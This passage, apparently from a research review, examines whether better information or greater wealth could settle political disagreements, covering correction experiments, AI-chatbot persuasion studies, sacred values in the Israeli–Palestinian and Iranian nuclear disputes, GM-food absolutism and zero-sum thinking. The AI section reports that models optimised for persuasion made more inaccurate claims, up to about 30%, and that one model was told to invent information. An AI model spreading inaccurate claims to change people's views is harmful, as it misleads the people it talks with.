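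Hannon replies that Peterson and Iyengar paid less than earlier researchers had and asked about especially divisive topics. He adds that some people may turn down the money to show how strongly they support their side. This last reply makes his view hard to test, because both changing an answer and refusing to change it would then count as signs of insincerity. Neil Levy and Robert Ross question the earlier studies, suggesting that people who want the payment may give whatever answer they expect the researchers to count as correct. Hannon responds that questions such as whether unemployment has risen had no obvious mainstream answer.

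The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if people's sincerity depends on the topic. They may guess or cheer for their party when asked about statistics they have never looked up, but mean what they say about controversies they follow. If supporters of both parties already know the unemployment rate but answer insincerely, telling them the rate won't bring them together. Hannon accepts this, and thinks that hostility between the parties comes mostly from group loyalty and that reasoned debate can't reduce it.

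### When corrections change policy views

A more direct test is to correct people's factual beliefs and see whether their policy views change. Rekker tried this on four issues with 2,054 American voters in *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans* (2024). He told one group that the top tenth of households have 18 times the after-tax income of the bottom tenth, that immigrants and their children make up 26% of the population, that climate scientists are more than 99% sure that humans are the main cause of climate change, and that defence takes 11% of the federal budget. This did not bring Democrats' and Republicans' policy views significantly closer on any of the issues.

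Rekker had also asked people about their ideals, such as the share of the budget that should go to defence, and some of these did change. Democrats tended to overestimate defence spending by a wide margin. When they learned the true figure, they lowered their ideal to slightly below it, so they still wanted cuts. After learning how sure climate scientists are, many Republicans raised the level of certainty they would require before supporting costly action. This resembles Group B's revised estimate of lost growth, except that these people adjusted a standard instead of a belief.

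The defence result doesn't have to involve motivated reasoning, though. Few people have a definite percentage in mind. A Democrat who simply wants the government to spend less than it does now will name a figure just below whatever the current one turns out to be.

Other experiments that Rekker reviews found a similarly weak link between factual beliefs and attitudes on immigration. Telling Americans about the racial composition of the country or its share of foreign-born people made their beliefs more accurate but did little to change their attitudes. Danes didn't change their views even when they also learned about other characteristics of immigrants. But in a study by Grigorieff and colleagues (2020), such details made Republicans more supportive of legal immigration, while figures on the number of immigrants alone did not.

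The results on redistribution are more mixed. Republicans in California grew more supportive of a progressive income tax after learning how unequal incomes in their state were, which narrowed the gap between the parties. In another experiment, people changed their ideas of a fair income distribution but not their views on redistribution. A literature review found that information sometimes narrowed political divisions over redistribution and sometimes widened them.

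Corrections have had a clearer effect on views about foreign aid. In two studies, people became more willing to spend money on aid after learning what share of the budget it takes. Someone who says the government spends too much on aid is comparing what it spends with what they think it should spend, so correcting the first amount can change their view. Objections to immigration seldom depend on the exact percentage of immigrants, so correcting that percentage seldom changes them. When a correction fails to change policy views, the experiment may have corrected a fact those views didn't depend on.

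### Conversations with AI systems

A conversation can avoid this problem by starting from the reasons people give for their beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model then argued with them about that evidence. In the second of two experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, average belief in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false, 23% came to think it more likely false. Among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, belief fell by only 1.4 points and 1.5% made the same switch.

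The first experiment showed that evidence and reasoned argument made the conversation more effective. The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points, compared with 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade people without either. Telling the model to inform people rather than persuade them made no detectable difference, and neither did warning participants that the model would try to change their minds. The experiment could have missed moderate differences in both cases.

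These results count against the idea that conspiracy beliefs are mostly cheerleading. Someone who only pretends to believe that the moon landing was faked has no reason to be more impressed by facts than by a sympathetic story. The results also suggest that such beliefs are less resistant to evidence than accounts of motivated reasoning imply. Even people who considered the theory very important to their worldview changed their ratings substantially, by 9.8 points relative to the unrelated conversation, compared with 14.7 points for everyone else. But the average participant still thought the theory more likely true than false.

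DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, used the same approach for beliefs closer to ordinary politics. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that immigrants gain jobs at natives' expense. After three rounds of conversation, 34% of people had gone from at least moderately agreeing with the view to rejecting it. The researchers measured this immediately afterwards, so it isn't clear how long the change lasts. The economists' consensus on rent control also isn't purely factual, since calling a policy beneficial involves a judgement about whose benefit counts.

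Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party and saw a picture of the head of OpenAI with one of that party's politicians. This warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and only 22% of those participants reversed their views. They also wrote and argued more, as theories of motivated reasoning predict. They were readier to resist the AI's arguments, even though the arguments available to it were no worse.

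### How long the effects last and how accurate the facts are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, measured policy views directly. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to AI models about 707 political issues. The average version of the AI moved people's agreement with a policy by 9.4 percentage points. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, moving views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Reframing the issue in moral terms was less effective than the simple instruction.

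Policy views can therefore respond to information about the policy itself. But the researchers told the AI which side to take on a politically balanced set of issues, so its ability to move people in either direction doesn't necessarily mean it helps them agree on the facts.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to the researchers' checks. Telling a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information reduced this share from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Developers could probably build an accurate system that persuades nearly as well, but those who optimise only for persuasion are likely to get more errors.

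The effects vary greatly in how long they last. Costello and colleagues report that the fall in conspiracy beliefs in their original 2024 study was substantively unchanged after two months. In the British study, between 36 and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* covered 1,947 people with reservations about climate change or action against it. The most common reservation was that climate change has natural causes. According to Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, about 36% of the effect remained after a month, while in another study of climate scepticism the effect had disappeared within two weeks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that people do not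 become lastingly better at recognising falsehoods themselves.

People also get facts about each other wrong. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans spent ten minutes discussing environmental policy with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. Afterwards, their estimates of that party's views were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and they felt warmer towards its members. The people whose estimates improved most also warmed most. This supports the idea that mistakes about opponents cause some of the hostility, which was behind the trials by Noray and colleagues, though a pleasant conversation could have produced both changes.

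### Whether moral views change too

Most of these experiments measured beliefs about the world or support for policies, and policy support depends on both beliefs and values. Remshard and colleagues measured knowledge and policy support separately in 1,201 people already concerned about the climate. Participants who used an AI system with specialist knowledge ranked the effects of actions such as giving up a car more accurately than people who received no help, but the system didn't increase their support for climate policies. That support already averaged about 85 out of 100, so it had little room to rise.

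Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to change moral judgements directly. They asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager's decision to promote a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts a person had rated above five and for strictness on acts they had rated below five. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had also given low ratings, the low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7.

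This is weak evidence that values changed. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, whatever happens in between. The comparison scenarios, which people discussed with a neutral chatbot, had average ratings near the middle of the scale, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues say further analyses rule out drift as the explanation, but the sample is small. The chatbot may also have changed people's beliefs about the acts, for example by suggesting a decent motive for the manager. And if it did change their values, it pushed different people in opposite directions, so the result gives no reason to think better-informed people would come to share a morality.

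### Which disagreements information could settle

Better information has the best chance of settling a disagreement when the answer is known, people haven't seen the evidence, and their position depends on it. Disagreements over the cost of foreign aid meet all three conditions. Some disputes about rent control probably do too, if they are about how the policy affects the supply of housing. The AI experiments suggest that such disagreements are more common than earlier research on corrections implied, because many of those corrections didn't address people's actual reasons.

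The prospects are worse where the evidence is unsettled, as it was for the statements Barron and colleagues chose, because people can then hold whichever belief suits their values. New research could settle some of these questions. It would help less when people respond to the evidence by changing their standards, like the Republicans who asked for more certainty about the climate. It would also help little where the two sides already agree on the facts, as Democrats and Republicans largely did about the number of immigrants.

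Even good evidence has to reach people from a source they trust. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon note that climate sceptics often avoid climate science, and report that sceptics engaged with it more when an AI had subtly reworded the headlines. But if people come to see AI systems as partisan, as the warnings about ChatGPT encouraged them to, those systems will settle fewer disagreements, however accurate they are.

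## Values that people say they will not trade

Some people mean it when they say they would support a policy whatever its effects. A better forecast can't change their minds, because their position never depended on one. More wealth may not resolve the conflict either, if nothing could compensate them for giving way.

Psychologists use the term "sacred value" for a value that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods. It need not be religious. *A Taboo Exchange*, in Scientific American, points out that some people wouldn't root against their home team for any sum. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) uses the term "protected value" for much the same thing and defines it in economic terms. If somebody would accept $50 for the loss of a tree, money can replace trees at $50 each. For a person with a protected value, the rate is infinite,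 so no payment is enough for even one tree.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for the exchange of a sacred value for something ordinary, such as cash. People react to the mere offer with anger and disgust. They find it easier to trade one sacred value for another. For example, they are more willing to sell an organ for transplant when told it is the only way to prevent a death, because saving lives is sacred too.

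### Peace deals for settlers, refugees and students

Most early research on taboo trade-offs asked American students about imaginary situations. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, instead surveyed people living in the West Bank and Gaza about their own conflict. They questioned 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, many of whom would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state; 535 Palestinian refugees, who claim a right to return to the lands and homes inside Israel that Palestinians lost in 1948; and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

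Everyone in the experiments opposed compromise on the issue at stake. To find out who held it sacred, the researchers asked participants whether any benefit to their people, however great, could justify a compromise. They called those who said no "moral absolutists". By this test, 46% of the settlers were absolutists about the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of return, and around 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

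Each participant then read a hypothetical peace deal in one of three versions, chosen at random. The plain version asked for a painful concession in exchange for peace. Another version added a material gain. In the symbolic version, the other side also gave up something that it held sacred, in a way that the researchers designed to have no practical value. These are four of the six deals, all of which included both a Jewish state and a Palestinian one:

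| Group | Plain deal | Added material gain | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to the right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's historic right to the land |
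| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

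Among settlers and students who opposed the deal but didn't hold the issue sacred, those who read a version with added material gains felt less anger and disgust, and were less inclined to support violent opposition, than those who read the version without them. Among absolutists, who did hold the issue sacred, the added gains increased anger and support for violence. Researchers call this the backfire effect.

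Among the absolutists, symbolic concessions reduced the students' odds of intense anger and disgust by nearly half compared with the plain deal. They reduced the refugees' odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack by about as much, and the settlers' odds of strongly supporting a violent response by three-quarters. Changes in odds look larger than the same changes expressed as ordinary percentages. If 40% of the students had been intensely angry about the plain deal, cutting their odds by nearly half would leave about 26% intensely angry. The effect on the settlers' average support for violence was only borderline statistically significant.

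### Why money hardened refusal and recognition softened it

Ginges and colleagues think people follow a rule against measuring the sacred on the same scale as ordinary goods. On their account, an offer of money breaks this rule by proposing an exchange rate, and a larger offer draws more attention to that rate. One person's loss of something sacred can still balance another's, because both losses belong on the same scale.

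Another explanation is that an offer of money is an insult, because it implies that the other side thinks you can be bought. Anger would then be a sensible response, not a breakdown of reasoning. But this can't be the whole explanation if the insult has to come from the enemy, because the pattern was the same in both deals for settlers. In the first, the money came from the United States, Israel's ally. In the second, nobody paid anything, and the added gain was a life of peace and prosperity.

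Another possible explanation is that the symbolic concessions gave people something they wanted. One of the deals for refugees had Israel recognise the historic legitimacy of the right of return, which is part of what the refugees demand. If so, the absolutists were weighing gains and losses after all, but the gains they cared about weren't material. The researchers can fairly rule out that people saw the concessions as a practical sign of good faith, because participants who read the symbolic versions were no more confident that the deal would be carried out successfully.

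The paper quotes interviews from June 2006 in which leaders on both sides set similar conditions for negotiating. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said he had no objection in principle to a Palestinian state within the 1967 borders, but that Israel must apologise for 1948 before any talks on the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

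### Iran's nuclear programme

The land and the holy city have been sacred for centuries, but newer values can provoke the same reaction. For *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues surveyed 1,997 Iranians online. A smaller study in 2009 had suggested that some Iranians treated the nuclear programme as sacred, but it hadn't distinguished nuclear energy from nuclear weapons, so the researchers ran a separate experiment on each.

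In the energy experiment, 193 of 1,418 people (14%) held the programme sacred, saying that Iran shouldn't stop it no matter how great the benefits. Everyone considered a deal in which both Iran and Israel would surrender their nuclear energy facilities to the United Nations. Some were told that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face further sanctions if it refused. People who held the programme sacred approved of the deal less, and expected more public anger over it, when it came with either the money or the threat. Everyone else responded about the same to each version, so the $40 billion didn't noticeably raise approval even among people who were willing to trade.

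In the second experiment, 579 people answered questions about nuclear weapons. Again, 13% said that no benefit would be enough, but neither money nor threats hardened their refusal. Dehghani and colleagues note that the Iranian government presented nuclear energy as a national right, while many religious leaders had declared nuclear weapons forbidden. Participants were also more likely to see energy than weapons as a religious duty and a condition of respect. This may explain why the results differed from those of the first experiment, but the difference is uncertain because only 75 people held weapons sacred and a direct comparison of the two experiments did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

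The sample was young, mostly male and highly educated, and over 40% lived abroad, so 14% isn't a good estimate of the share of all Iranians who hold the programme sacred. The share was slightly higher among respondents inside the country, at 15%, and higher still in the more rural provinces. People who held the programme sacred also felt closer to the government, and a small group can matter a great deal if it includes the people who make the decision.

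### How values become sacred

In *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (2012), Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues suggest that people make ordinary things sacred by including them in rituals, and do so more readily when their group is in danger. Gandhi did something like this with salt during the campaign against British rule in India.

Researchers followed 600 young Palestinians from 2006 to 2011. By the end, 90% held sovereignty over East Jerusalem sacred, 84% the right of return, and 87% the refusal to recognise a Jewish right to Israel, even when the question offered a Palestinian state whose people would live peaceful and happy lives. The link between taking part in religious ritual and holding an issue sacred was stronger among those who had perceived more danger to Palestinians in earlier years. This pattern held for Jerusalem and the right of return, but not clearly for recognition.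 The researchers did not assign religious participation or perceived danger, so other differences among the young people could explain the pattern.

Researchers surveyed 334 people in the United States and found that those who prayed and attended services more often held slightly more positions sacred. In a small experiment that followed, 56 people in New York reported which of 20 positions, on subjects such as gun ownership and the death penalty, they wouldn't give up for any sum of money. Those who had first answered questions about their religious practice refused to give up 15.9 positions on average, compared with 13.5 for the rest. Since a few survey questions could raise the number, some of these values may not have been firmly fixed beforehand.

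Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (2013) argue in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* that sacred values also resist social pressure. They asked 1,200 Palestinians to rank the importance of eight values, including sovereignty over Palestinian borders and airspace. Some participants first read a reminder that Palestinians feel strongly about sovereignty or that Israelis oppose it. The reminders led people who didn't hold sovereignty sacred to rank it about one place higher. People who did hold it sacred ranked it the same with or without a reminder.

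This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Both reminders encouraged people to value sovereignty more, so the experiment doesn't show how believers would respond to fellow Palestinians urging them to compromise. The others may just have caught up, since the reminders raised their ranking of sovereignty to roughly the believers' existing level. Also, because 84% held sovereignty sacred, only about 40 people in each version of the survey did not.

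In a separate survey, 555 adolescents said what they would do if Israel invaded. Among those who held all three main issues sacred, 75% would stay to resist rather than take a chance to make the pilgrimage to Mecca, compared with 61% of the others. Since most of the others would also stay, sacred values add to a willingness to fight that has other sources too.

The research on threat makes it harder to divide conflicts into those over scarcity and those over values. If danger turns land or water into something sacred, a dispute that began over a scarce good can become a value conflict and outlast the shortage. Security and plenty might then prevent new sacred values from forming but do little to change existing ones. Sheikh and colleagues say that values can lose their sacredness, but that nobody yet knows how.

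### Gaza since October 2023

Atran, Rodriguez-Gomez and colleagues (2025, *How Gaza Sees the 2023-2025 War and the Future of the Israel-Palestine*) surveyed Gazans in early January 2025, shortly before a ceasefire, to test whether people who had lost nearly everything would give up political aims for food and shelter. Many had not given up those aims. According to the researchers' account in Dialogue Initiatives' *The Unreality of Day-After Scenarios for Gazans*, 61% were committed to the right of return, 53% to Islamic law and 50% to sovereignty. These shares are lower than those in the older surveys, but the questions and samples differed, so the comparison isn't good evidence that commitment has faded. Atran and colleagues also found that people who saw the enemy as more human were more willing to make sacrifices for peace.

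Other recent research suggests that Israelis and Palestinians as a whole are more flexible than their absolutists. ScienceBlog's *Study Reveals Possible Paths to Israeli-Palestinian Peace Despite Current Crisis* describes a study published in January 2025 that used a survey of nearly 1,900 Israelis and Palestinians from 2022, before the war. The study found dozens of possible peace agreements that both sides preferred to the status quo. Arab News' *Israelis, Palestinians share negativity but there may be hope* describes a joint survey from 2024, in which support for a two-state solution was low and majorities on each side thought the other had lost its humanity. That survey still found some room for compromise when people heard about more options and incentives. Incentives can raise support in a population as a whole while hardening the opposition of its absolutists.

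### Small risks and large benefits

When people say that no benefit would be great enough to justify an act, they may not have thought of many benefits. Baron and Leshner tested this with seven small experiments, mostly on students. In one, 50 students considered 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or dumping factory waste in a river. On average, they said that 57% of the acts were never acceptable, however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of exceptions. They thought of one for about half of their absolute refusals, but withdrew only about a tenth of the refusals. In a later experiment with 63 people, participants who did the same exercise for only some issues reduced their absolute refusals on those issues from 48% to 34%, but hardly changed their answers on the others.

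Risk provides a sharper test. Suppose that an act brings a benefit worth *B* and has a probability *p* of causing a harm worth *L*. Someone who weighs the two will accept the act if

*B* > *p* × *L*

If *L* is infinite, then *p* × *L* is infinite too, however small the risk. A person with a truly absolute value should therefore refuse any risk.

Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine approving a new genetically engineered wheat. The benefits ranged from bigger profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the harms from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species. When people said that the wheat was unacceptable unless there was no harm, they still approved it 43% of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and 7.5% of the time if the chance of harm was one in ten. Someone who accepts the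 smaller risk but not the larger one is giving the harm a finite weight, between ten and ten million times that of the benefit.

Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125, in case people were rounding one in ten million down to zero. People were less willing to accept larger amounts of harm, even though they had said the value was absolute. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

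Calling these values "weakly held" goes too far, because most of the refusals survived the request for exceptions, and in more than half of the wheat cases people turned down even the tiniest risk. The participants were also answering a short questionnaire about dolphins and forests for a few dollars. Ginges and colleagues chose settlers and refugees because they doubted that results from such samples apply to people whose homes and history are at stake. The experiments are good evidence that saying "never" in a survey doesn't prove a value is infinite, but we can infer little from them about what would make a refugee give up the right of return.

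### Opposition to modified food

People have long argued about whether opponents of genetically modified food who claim not to care about consequences really don't. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a 2013 survey of Americans. Of the 803 respondents who gave consistent answers, 64% opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and 71% of these opponents agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". On a nine-point scale, this group rated their disgust at the thought of somebody eating modified food at 5.5, compared with 4.4 for other opponents. Scott and colleagues concluded that arguments about risks and benefits won't influence many of the opponents. If they are right, nearly half of Americans have a residual value conflict with supporters of the technology.

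Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein replied in *No Absolutism Here* (2016) that the same data support the opposite conclusion. Gray's theory that moral judgement depends on perceived harm predicts that these opponents think the food is dangerous. Among the supposed absolutists, perceived risk accounted for 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgements as disgust did. The comparison may understate the role of disgust, because the analysis also controlled for anger, and people who feel one of these emotions usually feel the other. It also doesn't show which comes first, since people who find the food repulsive may then decide that it is dangerous, much as values influenced beliefs in the experiment by Barron and colleagues.

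A more direct approach is to ask the opponents what they meant. Royzman and colleagues, in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, ran five studies of the statement about prohibition. Most of the apparent absolutists either didn't understand the statement or couldn't give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't answer it validly, hardly any absolutists remained. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, most said they would welcome it there.

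That last result comes from asking people to suppose that the facts are settled, so it bears closely on what disagreement would remain if they were. It suggests that most opposition to modified food is a disagreement about facts. The near-disappearance of absolutists is less convincing. People who reject modified food on principle may find it hard to take the idea of a safe version seriously, and a screening test could exclude them.

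Scott and colleagues still hold their view. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports that 81% of American opponents, 87% of German ones and 93% of French ones said that consequences made no difference to them. These people were also more willing than other opponents to engage in activism. But people who think a food is poisonous also have a good reason to campaign against it. Repeating the survey in more countries shows that many opponents give this answer, but the dispute is over what they mean by it.

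### Hypothetical offers and bluffs

The same doubt applies to the backfire effect. Nobody in the West Bank or Iran received any money, and people lose nothing by refusing a hypothetical billion dollars. Refusal is very common in such surveys. On a longer version of the American questionnaire, which included items as trivial as preferring Macs to PCs, the average person refused to sell 22 of 31 positions at any price. But Sheikh and colleagues cite an experiment by Gregory Berns and others in which people could auction off their positions for real money, and participants' earlier answers strongly predicted whether they would.

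People also have a good reason to exaggerate, but the backfire effect is hard to dismiss as haggling over price. A homeowner who insists that the house isn't for sale may get a better offer. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often make false claims of this kind, and a refugee answering a political survey could see it as part of the negotiation. But if the absolutists were holding out for more money, an offer of more money should have pleased them, or at least not made them angrier. It is also unclear why they would soften in response to a concession with no cash value. In surveys in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, Lim and Baron found that posturing didn't seem to explain protected values. Some people may, however, be bargaining for recognition.

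It could matter more that the sums were rather small. Fewer than four million Palestinians lived in the West Bank and Gaza in 2007, so a billion dollars a year comes to a little over $250 each. That might be just enough to make the offer look like a bribe without changing anyone's life. Abundance would mean far larger sums, and we can't tell from the experiments how people would respond to them. The version of the offer that promised peace and prosperity comes closest to abundance, and it backfired too.

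The effect has appeared in several places. Besides the two studies in Iran, Sheikh and colleagues list studies of Islamic law in Indonesia and of the disputes over Kashmir and the Babri mosque in India. However, overlapping teams did this research, so it is less reassuring than several independent replications would be. Some of the central results also rely on one-tailed tests, which reach statistical significance more easily because they look for an effect in only one direction. In Iran, the fall in approval among people who held nuclear energy sacred was significant only on such a test (p = 0.041). Summaries sometimes overstate the findings. The University Record's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* quotes Atran and Ginges as writing that some Iranians "more violently opposed" deals that came with aid, but the study measured approval and expected anger,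 not violence.

Material offers probably harden some people's refusal to trade in some conflicts. It is much less certain how many people react this way, and whether they would do so if the offer were real.

### Refusing payment and refusing every settlement

A person can refuse any amount of compensation and still accept a settlement. Hamad's demand for an apology before negotiations appears to be a refusal of this kind. Other people reject any settlement that leaves the other side with what it wants. Surveys that ask whether any benefit would be great enough put both groups in the same category. The 2007 study doesn't separate them either, because it measured anger and support for violence, and someone who is less angry after an Israeli apology may still vote against the deal.

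Plenty could help with people who refuse only payment, as long as nobody offers it in exchange for a concession. All the experiments tied the gain to a concession. A family that grows rich without giving up its claim has not made a taboo trade-off, and it may have fewer other reasons to fight. Many settlers and refugees presumably want good housing, jobs and safety as well as the land, and plenty would supply most of these. Atran and Ginges suggest that apologies and signs of respect can make talks about material matters possible. After that, money can pay for new homes and roads without anyone trading something sacred for it.

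The form of the value affects what such a settlement might look like. Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) proposed that protected values are rules about actions rather than their consequences. Some people who want to protect forests, for example, think they shouldn't buy shares in a logging company even if their purchase would make no difference to any forest. Similarly, someone might refuse to sign away a right but accept not exercising it. An agreement that lets them keep the claim without acting on it could satisfy them, though their opponents may still see the claim as a threat.

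Abundance would also prevent some conflicts between sacred values. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as cancer surgery for the poor or the protection of rainforests. In 23% of the cases where people said they would not trade either value, they also said that choices like this can always be avoided. That belief is unrealistic for a government with a tight budget, but it would be much closer to the truth for a very rich one.

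However, even people who are willing to trade would need much larger payments in a richer world, because extra money matters less to people who already have more. Governments that now settle disputes by paying the losers might find this less effective.

Plenty seems less likely to help when people refuse every settlement. Scott and colleagues asked participants whether engineering plants and animals should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits, and whether it would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was acceptable. For 80% of participants, the two answers matched. If the opponents who said yes to both mean it, cheap unmodified food for anyone who wants it won't satisfy them, because they object to what other people grow and eat. A movement with a similar attitude to territory could spend its new wealth on weapons. Such people might still accept a moral trade, in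 which each side gives way on what matters less to it, but only if they don't have to give way on the sacred issue.

### Jerusalem

Abundance helps even less when the sacred thing is a particular place. When farmers and herders compete for grass and water in a drought, good rain or imported fodder can give both sides enough. But more wealth can't produce a second Jerusalem, which contains a hill that Jews revere as the site of their ancient temples and Muslims revere as the Noble Sanctuary, where the al-Aqsa mosque stands. Economists call something indivisible if its claimants can't split it without destroying most of what they value in it.

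When two heirs inherit a house, or any other ordinary good that can't be divided, the standard solution is for the one who wants it more to keep it and pay the other for half. The backfire effect suggests that this would fail in Jerusalem, because the payment itself would offend people. In the 2007 experiment, an offer of $1,000 a year for every Palestinian family made absolutist students angrier about losing sovereignty over East Jerusalem. They were less angry when Israel gave up its own sacred claim to the West Bank. That concession is also compensation, but in a form they regard as comparable to what they would lose.

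Whether a good is indivisible depends partly on what people want from it. Visitors can share a holy place by using different parts of it or coming at different hours. Today an Islamic trust handles the daily running of the Noble Sanctuary while Israel controls security around it, an uneasy division. Full sovereignty is harder to share, because it means having the final say, and two governments that disagree can't both have that. The dispute over worship and access could therefore have a practical solution, perhaps an expensive one that a rich world could easily afford. The dispute over who rules would remain for as long as both peoples insist on ruling alone. Although it looks like a conflict over a scarce good, since there is only one city, in practice it has to count as a residual value conflict, because it could end only if one or both sides changed what they would accept.

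## Value conflict in countries that grew richer

The surveys of sacred values made hypothetical offers of small sums. Economic growth has brought much larger, real gains. South Korea's income per person, for example, has risen more than twentyfold since 1960 after adjusting for inflation. Countries like this should provide some evidence of whether plenty reduces conflict or exposes differences in values. The test is imperfect because growth arrived together with schools, cities and television, and because people in rich countries still lack many things they want.

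### Whether one person's gain is another's loss

Growth may ease conflict by changing what people believe about wealth. In a village whose harvest never increases, a family can only get richer by taking a larger share, so its neighbours have good reason to resent its success. The anthropologist George Foster, who worked in rural Mexico in the 1960s, thought that people in many societies see all of life this way, and called this view the "image of limited good". Economists now call it zero-sum thinking.

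*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) measured this belief in a survey of about 20,400 Americans between 2020 and 2023. Participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that when an ethnic group becomes richer, it is generally at the expense of other groups. The others were similar claims about non-citizens and citizens, countries that trade with each other, and income classes. The economists combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

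People who agreed with one zero-sum statement tended to agree with the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. This is some evidence of a general outlook. Party loyalty would have weakened these correlations, because Democrats were more zero-sum than Republicans about income classes but less so about non-citizens.

People who scored higher on zero-sum thinking were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action for women and Black Americans, but also tighter limits on immigration. This unusual combination makes sense if they believe that the rich gained at the expense of the poor and that immigrants gain at the expense of citizens. Zero-sum thinking also helps explain divisions within the parties. The most zero-sum Democrats voted for Donald Trump in 2016 more often than other Democrats, and the most zero-sum Republicans supported redistribution more than other Republicans.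 When the economists dropped the statement closest to each policy from the index, the links between zero-sum thinking and policy views shrank by about half but remained clear.

Self-interest doesn't explain these links. In households earning less than $25,000, people at the top of the index scored 0.13 higher on support for redistribution (also measured from 0 to 1) than people at the bottom. In households earning over $100,000, the difference was 0.20. So rich people who think wealth comes at others' expense are more willing than other rich people to give up some of their own.

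Zero-sum thinking is largely a belief about how the economy works, so the disputes it causes are partly factual disagreements. But scarcity affects whether the belief is true. It was roughly accurate in a village with a fixed harvest but is mostly wrong in an economy that doubles every twenty years. Growth could therefore reduce conflict both by making goods less scarce and by giving people less reason to see each other's success as a threat.

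### Families and countries that moved up

Chinoy and colleagues looked for the origins of this outlook by asking participants to compare their household's income with other households', on a five-point scale, both now and when they were growing up. They asked the same about the childhoods of the participant's father and paternal grandfather. Participants' zero-sum index was 0.022 lower for each step they had risen above their parents, and lower by about as much for each step that earlier generations had risen. The pattern was stronger among people with the same current income, so it reflects the family's rise and not just how well off it is now.

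This finding is weaker evidence about abundance than it seems, because the steps measure rank. One family can move up the ranking only if another moves down, so growth can't move everyone up. Growth in the whole economy is more relevant.

Older Americans are less zero-sum in their thinking than younger ones. This may be because they grew up while the incomes of the poorer half of the country were rising fast, whereas those incomes were nearly flat when younger Americans were growing up. But people might also become less zero-sum with age. To separate the two explanations, the economists used the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in more than 100 countries since 1981. In 72 of them, people placed themselves on a ten-point scale between the view that people can only get rich at others' expense and the view that wealth can grow enough for everyone. Countries grew at different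 times, so the economists could account for age. They found that people whose country had grown faster during their first twenty years were less zero-sum as adults.

The effect is small, however. Each additional percentage point of annual growth lowered the answer by 0.0037 on a scale from 0 to 1. An adult who grew up in an economy growing by 5% a year, which makes it 2.65 times richer in twenty years, would answer 0.019 lower than one who grew up with no growth. That is about a sixth of a point on the original ten-point scale. The true effect may be larger, because a single question is a crude measure (among Americans, its correlation with the four-statement index was only 0.18).

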